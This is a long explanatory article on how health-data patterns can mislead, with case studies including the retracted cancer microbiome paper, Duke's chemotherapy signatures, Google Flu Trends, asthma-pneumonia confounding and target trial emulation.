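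Clusters can also reflect how patients receive care and how hospitals record it. People who see doctors frequently tend to collect more diagnoses, so a cluster of patients with many illnesses may partly be a cluster of frequent visitors. Doctors order some tests as a set, so the results appear or go missing together. US hospitals changed to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so an algorithm can separate patients treated before the change from those treated after it. If a cluster consists of heart failure patients who lack a measurement that every such patient should have, the most likely explanation is incomplete records.

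Researchers can check in three ways whether clusters reflect biology or how the data were collected. They can compare the clusters by hospital, year, insurer and number of visits, which should not differ much if the clusters reflect biology. They can repeat the clustering within a single hospital. They can also replace every test result with a note of whether the test was done, then run the algorithm again. If the same clusters appear, they probably come from doctors' decisions about testing.

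Results depend on definitions as much as on recording. Landré and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of count-based and clustering definitions of multimorbidity*, found that the share of 474,397 UK Biobank participants with several long-term illnesses at once ranged from 1.0%, for a group defined by clustering, to 35.3%, for one defined by counting illnesses. *Towards reproducible multimorbidity clustering in electronic health records*, a 2026 preprint, attributes the wide differences between the illness clusters that studies report to vague definitions of what a cluster is.

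The choice of algorithm can also change which patients get priority for help. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (Acharya and Yener, 2026) used several clustering methods to prioritize people for help with risks such as obesity and smoking. No method was consistently best, and methods with similar estimated benefits could pick different people. The paper also cites a comparison across three trials in acute lung failure, where group membership often depended on the algorithm, its random starting point and the biomarkers included.

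### Standards for validating and reporting clusters

Studies often do little to validate their clusters. *Uncovering Phenotypes in Sensorineural Hearing Loss*, a 2025 review, covered seven studies that used clustering to find types of hearing loss. Two did no validation, two compared the clusters with clinical measures, and one resampled its own data. Only two applied their model to more than one dataset. Clusters may fail to reappear in another study because the patients or methods differ, so *Identification of sensorineural hearing loss subtypes using unsupervised machine learning* (2026) advises researchers to compare these first.

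Long's review, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in December 2026, proposes a five-layer framework for validating clusters, a ten-stage workflow for putting them into use, and the Clustering Reporting and Evaluation Standard (CREST), an outline for describing a cluster analysis so that others can judge and repeat it. These address three problems: there is no definitive outcome to check clusters against, the results are sensitive to choices of method, and doctors find clusters hard to interpret. Long adds fairness to the usual technical checks because clusters can reproduce existing inequalities in who gets care and how doctors record it.

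CREST is a single author's initial proposal, not an agreed standard. Long works for IQVIA, which sells health data and analysis and would gain if clustering became more widely accepted. Long is nevertheless frank in the review about the method's poor record and examines why few clustering studies have changed clinical practice.

A larger group is developing a separate guideline called TRoCA, and Lisik, Shah and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for it in *Protocol for development of a checklist and guideline for transparent reporting*. Good reporting would let readers see how many algorithms, variables and cluster counts the researchers tried, but it would not make the clusters useful. In *Good things come in threes*, Lisik, De Kok and colleagues found that practical use of clusters is lacking and proposed a framework for judging whether they would help in the clinic.

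### How the spatial scan statistic finds geographic clusters

In a geographic cluster, the cases are usually real, but their closeness may be due to chance. In the earlier example, a town had nine cases of childhood leukaemia when three were expected. The probability of nine or more cases by chance is 0.0038, so in a country with 1,000 such towns, about four would have that many by chance.

The *spatial scan statistic*, which Martin Kulldorff published in 1997, accounts for all the places where a cluster could have appeared.

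1. Researchers divide the map into small areas and calculate the expected number of cases in each, given the size and ages of its population.
2. A computer draws circles of many sizes around the centre of each area, from that area alone up to a limit that is often half of the population.
3. It scores every circle that has more cases than expected.
4. It keeps the circle with the highest score.
5. It scatters the same total number of cases across the map at random, in proportion to the expected numbers, and finds the highest score again. It usually does this 999 times.
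6. The p-value is the share of maps, counting the real one, whose highest score is at least as high as the real one.

If a circle has c cases and E expected cases, and the whole map has C cases, the score is:

c × ln(c/E) + (C − c) × ln((C − c)/(C − E))

The score, a log-likelihood ratio, measures how much better the data fit if the circle has its own rate of disease than if the rate is the same everywhere. In a country with 3,000 cases, the town with nine cases where three were expected scores 3.9. A circle of ten towns with 50 cases where 30 were expected scores 5.6. The circle's rate is less extreme, but its excess is less likely to be due to chance because its population is larger.

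Suppose the computer looked only at single towns. In about 98% of the random maps, at least one of the 1,000 towns would have nine or more cases, so a town with nine cases would have a p-value of about 0.98. A town would need 13 cases to be significant at the 0.05 level.

The method's circles fit poorly if the cases follow a river or a road, and an outdated population count can make a growing suburb look like a cluster. Health departments can search for clusters in time as well as space, which helps them spot outbreaks early. New York City's health department has run such a scan every day for dozens of infectious diseases, and in 2015 the scan gave early warning of a large outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a type of pneumonia.

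### Drawing the boundary after seeing the cases

The scan statistic works because the computer draws its circles by the same rule on the real map and the random ones. Residents and journalists usually notice the cases first and then decide where the cluster begins and ends. Epidemiologists call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

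Suppose seven of the town's nine children with leukaemia lived in one neighbourhood, which has a sixth of the town's children. The expected number of cases there is half a case, so the neighbourhood has 14 times the expected number. Redrawing the boundary has raised the ratio from 3 to 14 and lowered the p-value from 0.004 to about one in a million, without any new cases. People can produce the same effect by starting the count in the year of the first case, or by adding other cancers until the total looks alarming.

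The fair test is to fix the area, the period and the disease, then count only new cases. With a rare cancer, this can take many years.

### What investigations of cancer clusters have found

In 2012, Michael Goodman and colleagues reviewed 428 investigations of suspected cancer clusters in the United States since 1990, covering 567 cancers that had worried residents. The investigators confirmed a higher rate than expected for 72 of them (13%). They linked three of the 72 to a suspected exposure, with varying certainty, and only one investigation found a clear cause.

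Investigations of most reported clusters have found no local cause, but local causes may be more common than this record suggests, because investigations have little statistical power when there are few cases. Suppose pollution doubled the rate of leukaemia in a town where three cases would normally be expected. A statistically significant result would require at least seven cases, and the chance of seeing that many would be only 39%. Cancer can also take decades to appear, and by then many people have moved away and nobody can measure what they were exposed to. Investigators are most likely to find a cause when the cancer is rare and has few known causes, such as mesothelioma, which is nearly always due to asbestos.

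The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry issued new guidance for health departments in 2022. It defines a cancer cluster as a higher than expected number of the same or related cancers in a group of people, in one area and over a defined period. Departments first collect details of the cancers and of any environmental concern, then compare the cases with the number expected from registry data. They consider a full study only if the evidence justifies one. The guidance also covers environmental hazards that worry a community before anyone has shown an excess of cancer, and it stresses regular communication with residents. Communication matters because the most common result is that the data cannot settle the question, which is hard for families to accept.

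### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from internet searches how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, up to two weeks before the CDC's figures came out. Its engineers compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC data and chose the 45 that together matched best. In held-out data from the following season, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

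The system then missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, which came outside the normal flu season, and Google revised the model. In early 2013, the system estimated about twice as many flu-related visits as the CDC recorded. David Lazer and colleagues showed in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

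Multiple comparisons explain part of the failure. With 50 million search terms and only 1,152 data points, many terms will match the flu season by coincidence. Google's engineers had to remove some, such as searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. The system was partly detecting winter, and testing it on held-out data from another ordinary winter could not reveal the mistake.

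The data also changed. Google began suggesting related search terms, which probably led more people to search for flu treatments, and alarming news reports may have prompted healthy people to search too. Lazer and colleagues still got better estimates by combining the searches with older CDC data than by using either source alone.

### AI and outbreak detection since 2025

Newer systems combine several sources of data. In 2025, Hongru Du and colleagues described PandemicLLM, a language model that forecasts whether COVID-19 hospital admissions in each US state will rise or fall. It uses past admissions along with written information about policies and new variants. In tests on 19 months of data, it outperformed existing models. But that epidemic was already known, and forecasting its course is a different task from detecting an unknown outbreak among thousands of harmless fluctuations. A detection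 system also needs to be tested for false alarms, since a health department that receives too many will stop investigating them.

Genetic evidence can help separate real outbreaks from coincidences. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built a system that compares the genomes of bacteria from hospital patients and alerts staff when two or more patients have nearly identical strains. A match is strong evidence that the infections are connected, even if the patients stayed in different wards and nobody had noticed a cluster. In 2025, the researchers used a model to estimate that two years of use at one hospital had prevented 62 infections and five deaths.

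## Does a biomarker reflect the disease or the way the data were processed?

Differences in laboratory work can create false biomarkers, just as differences in record-keeping can create false patient clusters. A test has *analytical validity* if it accurately and consistently measures what it is supposed to. A blood protein test lacks it if the result depends on which machine the laboratory used. A model trained on such results can look extremely accurate, even on held-out data, without having learned anything about the disease.

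### Batch effects, contamination and leakage

A *batch effect* is a difference between groups of samples that comes from how people collected, stored or processed them. Suppose researchers measure a protein in 100 people with cancer and 100 without, using two machines. The first machine gives much higher readings, and the laboratory happened to run 90 of the cancer samples and 10 of the others on it. Even if the protein has nothing to do with cancer, a model could classify 90% of people correctly just by inferring which machine produced each reading. It would do equally well on held-out people, because a random split leaves the same imbalance in both parts of the data.

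Each reading is a sum:

Reading = average + disease effect + batch effect + random error

If each machine measured samples from some people with cancer and some without, researchers can estimate the disease effect by comparing people measured on the same machine. If one machine measured all the cancer samples and the other measured the rest, the difference between the groups combines the disease effect with the batch effect (the difference due to the machines), and no correction can separate them. Researchers can prevent this by assigning samples to machines at random, but not after the data have been collected.

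*Contamination* is material in a sample that did not come from the patient, such as bacterial DNA from a technician's skin. It distorts results most when the sample contains little of what is being measured. A hundred stray bacterial fragments make no difference in a stool sample with millions, but in a sterile brain tumour they would be the only bacteria detected.

*Leakage* means information about the answer has slipped into a model's inputs. A model that predicts pneumonia will do very well if its inputs include the antibiotics that doctors prescribed after diagnosing the disease. Leakage can also happen during data processing, for instance if researchers use every patient's diagnosis to adjust the measurements before setting some patients aside for testing.

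Training adjusts a model to make its predictions match the known answers, whether the information it uses is biological or technical. Flexible models can use differences that a person would dismiss as trivial. A decision tree can split patients at any value, so a difference in the third decimal place works as well as a tenfold one if it corresponds to the diagnosis.

### The cancer microbiome

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) reports a search by Poore, Kopylova and colleagues for microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US database of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. Laboratories had sequenced the samples to study human genes, but sequencing machines also read the DNA of any microbes present. In 17,625 samples, the team counted the fragments (reads) that matched each of 1,993 groups of microbes, then trained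 models to recognise 33 types of cancer from the counts.

Most of the models were 95 to 100% accurate, and some needed only a blood sample. Rob Knight, who led the research, co-founded Micronoma to develop cancer tests based on it. The company had raised $17.5 million by August 2023, according to MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a model's usefulness when a disease is rare. Only 79 of the samples came from adrenal cancers, so a model that never predicted adrenal cancer would be right more than 99% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) noted in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* that, after the strictest removal of contaminants, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than never predicting the cancer in question. That comparison is harsh, because a useful model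 for a rare cancer can easily produce more false alarms than there are cases, which makes it less accurate than a model that never predicts the cancer.

Their other, stronger objection concerned the models' inputs. The adrenal model, one of the five, found 96% of the cancers, but its most important input by far was Hepandensovirus, a virus that infects crustaceans. The top inputs for other cancers included bacteria from seaweed and diseased coral, and a microbe from hot vents on the seabed.

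### Human DNA counted as bacterial

A larger reanalysis, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), found two separate errors. The first began with the removal of human DNA. Poore and colleagues kept the reads that did not match a standard human genome and compared them with 59,974 microbial genomes. But many human reads fail to match the standard genome, so the average sample still contained between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads, depending on the cancer.

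Many published bacterial genomes are unfinished drafts that contain stretches of human DNA by mistake. Because the team's database lacked the human genome, a leftover human read could match one of these stretches and count as bacterial. Gihawi and colleagues recounted the reads in 156 bladder samples using finished bacterial genomes and the human genome.

| Bacteria | Average reads per sample, original count | Average reads per sample, recount |
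|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

They also traced the error in a single bladder tumour. When they compared its reads with every *Streptococcus* genome available in 2016, about 1.4 million read pairs matched, but 98% of the matching reads were human. Adding the human genome to the database cut the *Streptococcus* matches to 10,792.

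This error made the counts wrong, but it does not easily explain how the models told 33 cancers apart, because human DNA is present in every cancer.

### The virus with no reads

The second error arose during *normalisation*, which means adjusting measurements to make samples comparable. Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 had no reads from Hepandensovirus and one had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers had the value 3.078874655 for this virus. Only 77 other samples in the database had a value that low. A model could therefore find 90% of the adrenal cancers with one rule based on this value, although none of them contained the virus.

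Zeros can turn into different numbers because of how normalisation works. The team first used Voom, a method designed for measuring gene activity in a single organism. It converts counts to logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, it adds a half to every count:

Value = log₂((count + 0.5) / (total reads + 1) × 1,000,000)

With this formula, a count of zero becomes −1 in a sample with a million reads and −3 in a sample with four million. The team then used supervised normalisation to remove the effects of technical factors such as the sequencing centre. Different centres had handled different cancers, so adjusting for the centre could also add a pattern to the data that identified the cancer.

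*Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (gtonkinhill, 2023), a blog post, describes a simulation of 200 samples from two made-up diseases with no real difference between them. When the diseases were spread randomly across four batches, normalisation caused no obvious problem. When one disease was much more common in some batches, the samples separated by disease after normalisation. The simulation does not establish what happened in TCGA. Supervised normalisation tries to preserve differences in one chosen variable. That variable was disease in the simulation, but Poore and colleagues chose sample type, such as tumour or blood, which is less likely to create a false signal for each cancer.

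Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but they showed that it had. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data could not distinguish any cancer from another. They then replaced the zeros with the published normalised values and ran the original team's code. The models for 32 cancers had a median sensitivity of 94% (the share of cases they found) and a median specificity of 90% (the share of other tumours they correctly ruled out). Fourteen of them matched or beat the published models on a standard measure of performance. The differences that the models used to tell cancers apart must therefore have come from the processing.

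### The replies and the retractions

Poore and colleagues first replied that the normalised values for Hepandensovirus differed by only 0.006, too little to matter. They added that thousands of papers had cited Voom. In their letter, Gihawi and colleagues correctly answered that a machine-learning model can use a small difference.

In another reply, which deserved more attention, Poore and colleagues used their critics' corrected counts, skipped normalisation, and looked only at three cancers sequenced at Harvard Medical School. The cancers still had different microbial profiles, but the samples had come from different hospitals, which could also explain the differences. In February 2024, the team published a longer reanalysis in the journal *Oncogene* and concluded that "cancer type-specific microbial signatures exist" in TCGA, as Retraction Watch reports.

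In *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) tested whether technical information alone could produce such results. They predicted cancer type with a median AUC of 0.975 using only the technical details that the team had tried to correct for, and no microbial data. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the cancer above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is random guessing. Within individual sequencing centres, the source of the tissue alone gave a median AUC of 0.92. A model can therefore score very well on TCGA without any microbial signal, although this does not prove that the data contain none.

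*Nature* retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024. By then, other papers had cited it 610 times. The editors wrote that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. But Knight maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

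More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. In one of them, published in *Nature Communications* in 2022, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin claimed to predict survival and drug response from the microbes in tumours. They reanalysed their data after the *Nature* retraction, could not reproduce their results and withdrew the paper (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

### Where cancer microbiome research stands in 2026

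Most cancers do not seem to have a microbial signature of their own. Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, analysed 16,369 tumour genomes from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project. After they removed contaminants, microbial DNA was consistently above the background level only in cancers of the bowel, stomach, oesophagus, and mouth and throat, where microbes normally live. A few other tumours contained plausible microbes, such as a virus known to cause a rare skin cancer.

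Gihawi and colleagues had reached an even narrower conclusion in 2025, that only bowel cancer could be reliably identified from its microbes. The two studies used many of the same British patients, so they are not independent. But Gihawi's team also found distinctive microbes in bowel cancers in two other collections, including a corrected version of TCGA.

Researchers still disagree about how much tumour microbes matter. An international group published a consensus article in *Cancer Cell* in March 2026. One of its senior authors, Maria Rescigno, calls the microbes "active modulators of tumor biology" in AZoLifeSciences' *Defining Tumor Microbiota for Improved Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* (2026), and another author wants the field to move beyond debating whether they are present. Moving on seems premature for the cancers in which Dohlman and colleagues found nothing above background.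 Both sides want stricter methods. The consensus group recommends confirming microbes with several techniques, and *Setting higher standards for reports of microbial species in human cancers* (Salzberg, Chia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the quality controls that such studies need.

### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

An earlier case did more direct harm because doctors used the faulty biomarkers to choose treatments. In *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* (2006), Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work against a patient's tumour. For each drug, they compared lab-grown cancer cells that were especially sensitive to it with cells that were especially resistant. They combined the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups into a "signature", then looked for that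 signature in patients' tumours.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the work because colleagues wanted to use it. The published descriptions were incomplete, so they had to reconstruct the analysis from the data and results. They described what they found in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009):

- Several lists of genes were off by one row, so each name belonged to the gene next to the right one. This made the lists wrong, but not necessarily the predictions.
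- For the drug pemetrexed, someone had swapped the labels for sensitive and resistant cells. Doctors who followed the signature would have given the drug to the patients least likely to benefit.
- The signature for cisplatin included four entries that Baggerly and Coombes could not reproduce with the software. Two were not even on the type of chip used to measure the genes.
- In the data used to test the signature for doxorubicin, some tumour samples appeared more than once, and some were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

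The Duke team corrected some mistakes but insisted that the method worked. Starting in 2007, Duke opened three trials that used the signatures to choose chemotherapy for people with lung or breast cancer, and more than 100 patients enrolled. Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked outside experts to review the science, but did not show them the latest criticism from Baggerly and Coombes. The reviewers supported the method, and the trials resumed in early 2010. Duke stopped them again that July, after *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar, and closed them permanently in November.

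Journals later retracted at least ten of the group's papers, including the 2006 one. In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by including false data in published papers and a grant application. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The signatures had apparently passed a test on patients' tumours, but the test data were faulty. Testing a model on new patients offers little protection against such errors if nobody outside the team can inspect the data and labels.

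### The 2012 recommendations

At the request of the US National Cancer Institute, the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, examined what had gone wrong. Its report, *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), covers tests that use a computer model to combine many molecular measurements. Before such a test influences treatment in a trial, the report recommends that developers do the following:

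1. *Lock the model.* They should fix every step from the raw measurement to the final result, including how to process the data and where to set the cut-off. The National Cancer Institute had found that another Duke test could place the same tumour in a different risk group when the software was run again.
2. *Confirm it on independent data.* The samples should have played no part in building the model, and ideally should come from another institution.
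3. *Release the data and code.* Other researchers should be able to repeat the whole analysis.
4. *Validate the test in a certified laboratory.* The laboratory should show that the final version of the test measures reliably.

The microbiome study was easier to check because Poore and colleagues had published their data and code. Their critics could run the original code on a table of zeros, whereas Baggerly and Coombes spent years working out what the Duke team had done. Even so, the criticism of the microbiome paper appeared three years after its publication, and open code helps only if somebody has the time and skill to examine it.

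### Checks before trusting a biomarker

Researchers should look up the model's most important inputs in the unprocessed data. In the adrenal cancer model, this would have revealed a column of zeros. They should also check the labels for a few patients against the original records, which could have exposed the reversed labels at Duke.

Researchers can run the whole pipeline on shuffled diagnoses, the same kind of permutation test that exposed the near-perfect correlations in depression research. They need to shuffle the diagnoses before any processing, because shuffling them later would miss leakage during normalisation. They should also shuffle only among samples from the same centre. Shuffling across all centres would break the link between centre and disease, so a model that merely recognised centres would fall to chance and seem to pass. If accuracy stays high after shuffling within centres,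 the model may be relying on the centre. Researchers can also test whether technical information alone predicts the disease.

One check is to run *negative controls*, which are samples that should contain nothing of interest. Dohlman and colleagues processed tubes with no added DNA and found skin bacteria in them. In samples that contained only human DNA, they found 0.1 to 0.3 microbial reads per million, and they treated anything above 0.1 as a possible signal. That threshold is lenient, since some of the controls exceeded it.

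Old datasets often have no negative controls. Dohlman and colleagues therefore also removed microbes that were about equally common in every type of cancer, because that pattern usually indicates contamination. This filter would also remove a microbe that really does live in all tumours.

Outsiders should rerun the code from the raw data, because a rerun that starts from the normalised table would reproduce the microbiome result perfectly.

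### Repeating the measurement in another laboratory

Rerunning the code cannot detect a bad measurement, so another laboratory should also measure the same samples. Suppose doctors recommend a drug when a patient's measured protein level is above 10, and chance measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2. A patient whose true level is 9 would be told to take the drug 31% of the time. If a second laboratory's machine reads 1.5 units too high, the same patient would be told to take it 60% of the time when tested there. Many patients near the cut-off would get different treatment depending on where the hospital sent their blood.

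Laboratories can also measure samples whose contents they already know. Dohlman and colleagues mixed human and microbial DNA in ratios from 1:1 to 1:100,000,000 and checked whether their method recovered the right amounts. The microbial counts largely matched the expected ratios, but contaminants generally made up a larger share of the microbial DNA as the mixtures became more dilute.

Two laboratories that use the same method may share its errors, so a different technique gives a stronger check. In their 2025 paper, Gihawi and colleagues compared sequencing with the standard clinical test for human papillomavirus, which causes some throat cancers, in 48 patients. The two methods disagreed about only one patient, whose tumour contained so much viral DNA that the clinical test was probably wrong. Only 11 patients were positive on the clinical test, too few to show how often sequencing would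 miss an infection. But this is good early evidence of analytical validity, and researchers already had strong reasons to expect the virus in these tumours.

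## Is the pattern causal, or produced by how people are treated and recorded?

Even accurate measurements can mislead, because health records describe what doctors and hospitals did as well as how ill patients were. A model can learn a doctor's habit or a hospital's routine and still predict well for held-out patients from the same hospital. But if someone uses the prediction to change treatment, the pattern may disappear or reverse because doctors are now acting differently.

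### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a US project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

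Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if sent home and 5% would die if treated in intensive care, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. A model trained on the records would correctly predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma, as long as doctors kept sending them to intensive care. If a hospital sent them home because of that prediction, 20% would die.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma error, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same error but let them see and change the weight given to asthma.

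Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer readable model on 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Asthma again predicted a lower risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. None of the model's 46 inputs recorded treatment.

Doctors' decisions can also make a good treatment look harmful. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who are doing badly, those patients may die more often than others even if the drug helps them. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*.

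### When the timing of a test predicts better than its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted who would be alive three years after that year ended. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. For 174 of the tests, the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those.

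Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even those with an abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%) count. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the difference.

Each of these models used only one type of test, so timing may add less to a model that has the whole record. But if a model relies on timing, its predictions could change when a hospital reschedules blood tests, even if the patients' health hasn't changed.

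Recording habits can also produce patterns that look biological. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that arose at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients. Researchers had first attributed the rhythm to the body clock.

### Associations created by who is included

Suppose two unrelated illnesses each affect 10% of a town's 10,000 people. The hospital admits half of the people who have only one of the illnesses, three quarters of those who have both, and 2% of those who have neither. Of the 525 hospital patients with the first illness, 75 (14%) also have the second, compared with 450 (74%) of the 612 patients without the first. In a model trained on the hospital's records, each illness would appear to protect against the other.

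Researchers can introduce this kind of selection themselves by keeping only patients with plenty of data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, so requiring many results skews the sample towards sicker patients.

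UK Biobank has the opposite bias. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, found that at ages 70 to 74, death rates were 46% lower for male participants than for men in the general population, and 56% lower for female participants than for women. They argue that links between exposures and diseases can apply widely even if the participants are not representative.

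van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, tested this claim in the reweighting study that Chiolero describes. They used census data to estimate how likely each kind of person was to volunteer, then gave more weight to participants from groups that rarely did. A participant from a group in which 2% joined would count five times as much as one from a group in which 10% joined.

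Before weighting, participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely to report poor health than younger ones. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely to report it. Across a set of such comparisons, weighting removed 87% of the bias on average. It also raised the *hazard ratio*, which compares two groups' death rates, from 1.34 to 2.03 for people who did no physical activity compared with very active people. Links between other lifestyle habits and death changed little, so Fry and colleagues' argument holds for some exposures but not all.

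The weights can correct only for differences that the census records, such as education, employment and home ownership. If people who worry about their health are more likely to volunteer, some bias will remain. Weighting also reduces precision, leaving UK Biobank with the statistical power of a representative sample about a third of its size.

### Using cost to measure need

A model can also be accurate about the wrong outcome. US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs.

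Black patients had on average 1.9 active chronic illnesses, 58% more than white patients' 1.2. Yet their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540), because unequal access meant less was spent on Black patients with the same needs. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

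Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure, which measure health more directly than cost does. Testing the algorithm's cost predictions on new patients would not have revealed the problem.

### Drawing a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows which variables researchers think affect which others. It helps them decide what to adjust for.

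1. They write down the treatment, the outcome and everything that might affect either, including things nobody measured.
2. They draw an arrow from each cause to its effects.
3. They trace every route that connects the treatment to the outcome.
4. They adjust for common causes of the two. To estimate the treatment's full effect, they do not adjust for its consequences. They also avoid adjusting for, or selecting patients by, something that both the treatment and the outcome affect.

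A causal diagram of the pneumonia example would have one arrow from asthma to death and another from asthma to intensive care, which reduces deaths. The model estimated the combined result of both, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without intensive care.

The method assumes the diagram is right. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one thing has no effect on another, and data alone often cannot show whether that is true. Algorithms can propose diagrams, but Acharya and Yener treat theirs only as possible structures. Even with a correct diagram, adjusting by matching or regression, the usual methods, works only if researchers know all the confounders and have measured them well, as *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions* points out.

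### Designing the study as if it were a trial

*Target trial emulation* means designing an observational study to copy a randomised trial that could answer the same question. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach.

1. Researchers write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatments they will compare, the outcome and the length of follow-up.
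2. They find patients in the records who met the entry criteria and identify which treatment each one began.
3. They start following every patient at "time zero", when the patient becomes eligible and starts one of the treatments.
4. They adjust for differences between the groups to imitate random assignment.

The third step prevents *immortal time bias*. Suppose researchers compare lung cancer patients who had surgery within six months of diagnosis with patients who had none. A patient who dies in the second month while waiting for surgery is counted in the no-surgery group. Everyone in the surgery group must have survived until the operation, so surgery looks more effective than it is. One solution is to put a copy of each patient's record in each group at diagnosis and stop following a copy once the patient's treatment no longer fits that group. Researchers then weight the remaining copies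 to account for those they stopped following.

Such mistakes can reverse a result. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of an ovarian cancer treatment in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, suggesting a large benefit. An emulation gave 1.12 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial.

Copying a trial also means comparing people who are just starting a treatment with people who are not. An early study of hormone therapy compared existing users with non-users and suggested that it protected women against heart disease, but women who had been harmed soon after starting were less likely to be among the existing users. A later trial found a higher risk with the therapy, and so did a reanalysis of the original data that compared women who started it with women who did not.

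Emulation prevents design errors but does not remove confounding. If doctors choose a treatment because a patient looks frail and nobody records frailty, the treatment groups will still differ.

The Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial (TARGET) guideline, published in 2025, is a 21-item checklist for reporting these studies. Authors using it specify each part of the imagined trial, explain how they copied it with the available data, and state the assumptions behind a causal conclusion. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, say it covers emulations of trials that randomise individuals to parallel groups. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that the journal *PLOS Medicine* asks authors to follow it when reporting new emulation studies. A study that meets the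 checklist can still be wrong, but readers will find its weak points more easily.

### How often emulations agree with trials

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulated results with those from the original trials. "Close" emulations matched the trial's comparison treatment and outcome well, and avoided features that are hard to copy, such as treatment that starts in hospital.

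| Measure of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 79% | 87% |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

Small studies can more easily meet the second measure, because an imprecise estimate is compatible with a wide range of results. The researchers also carried out every emulation after the trial's results were published, so they could have preferred analyses that matched. Agreement may be worse when the trial's result is not yet known. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies tended to markedly overestimate the benefits of treatment.

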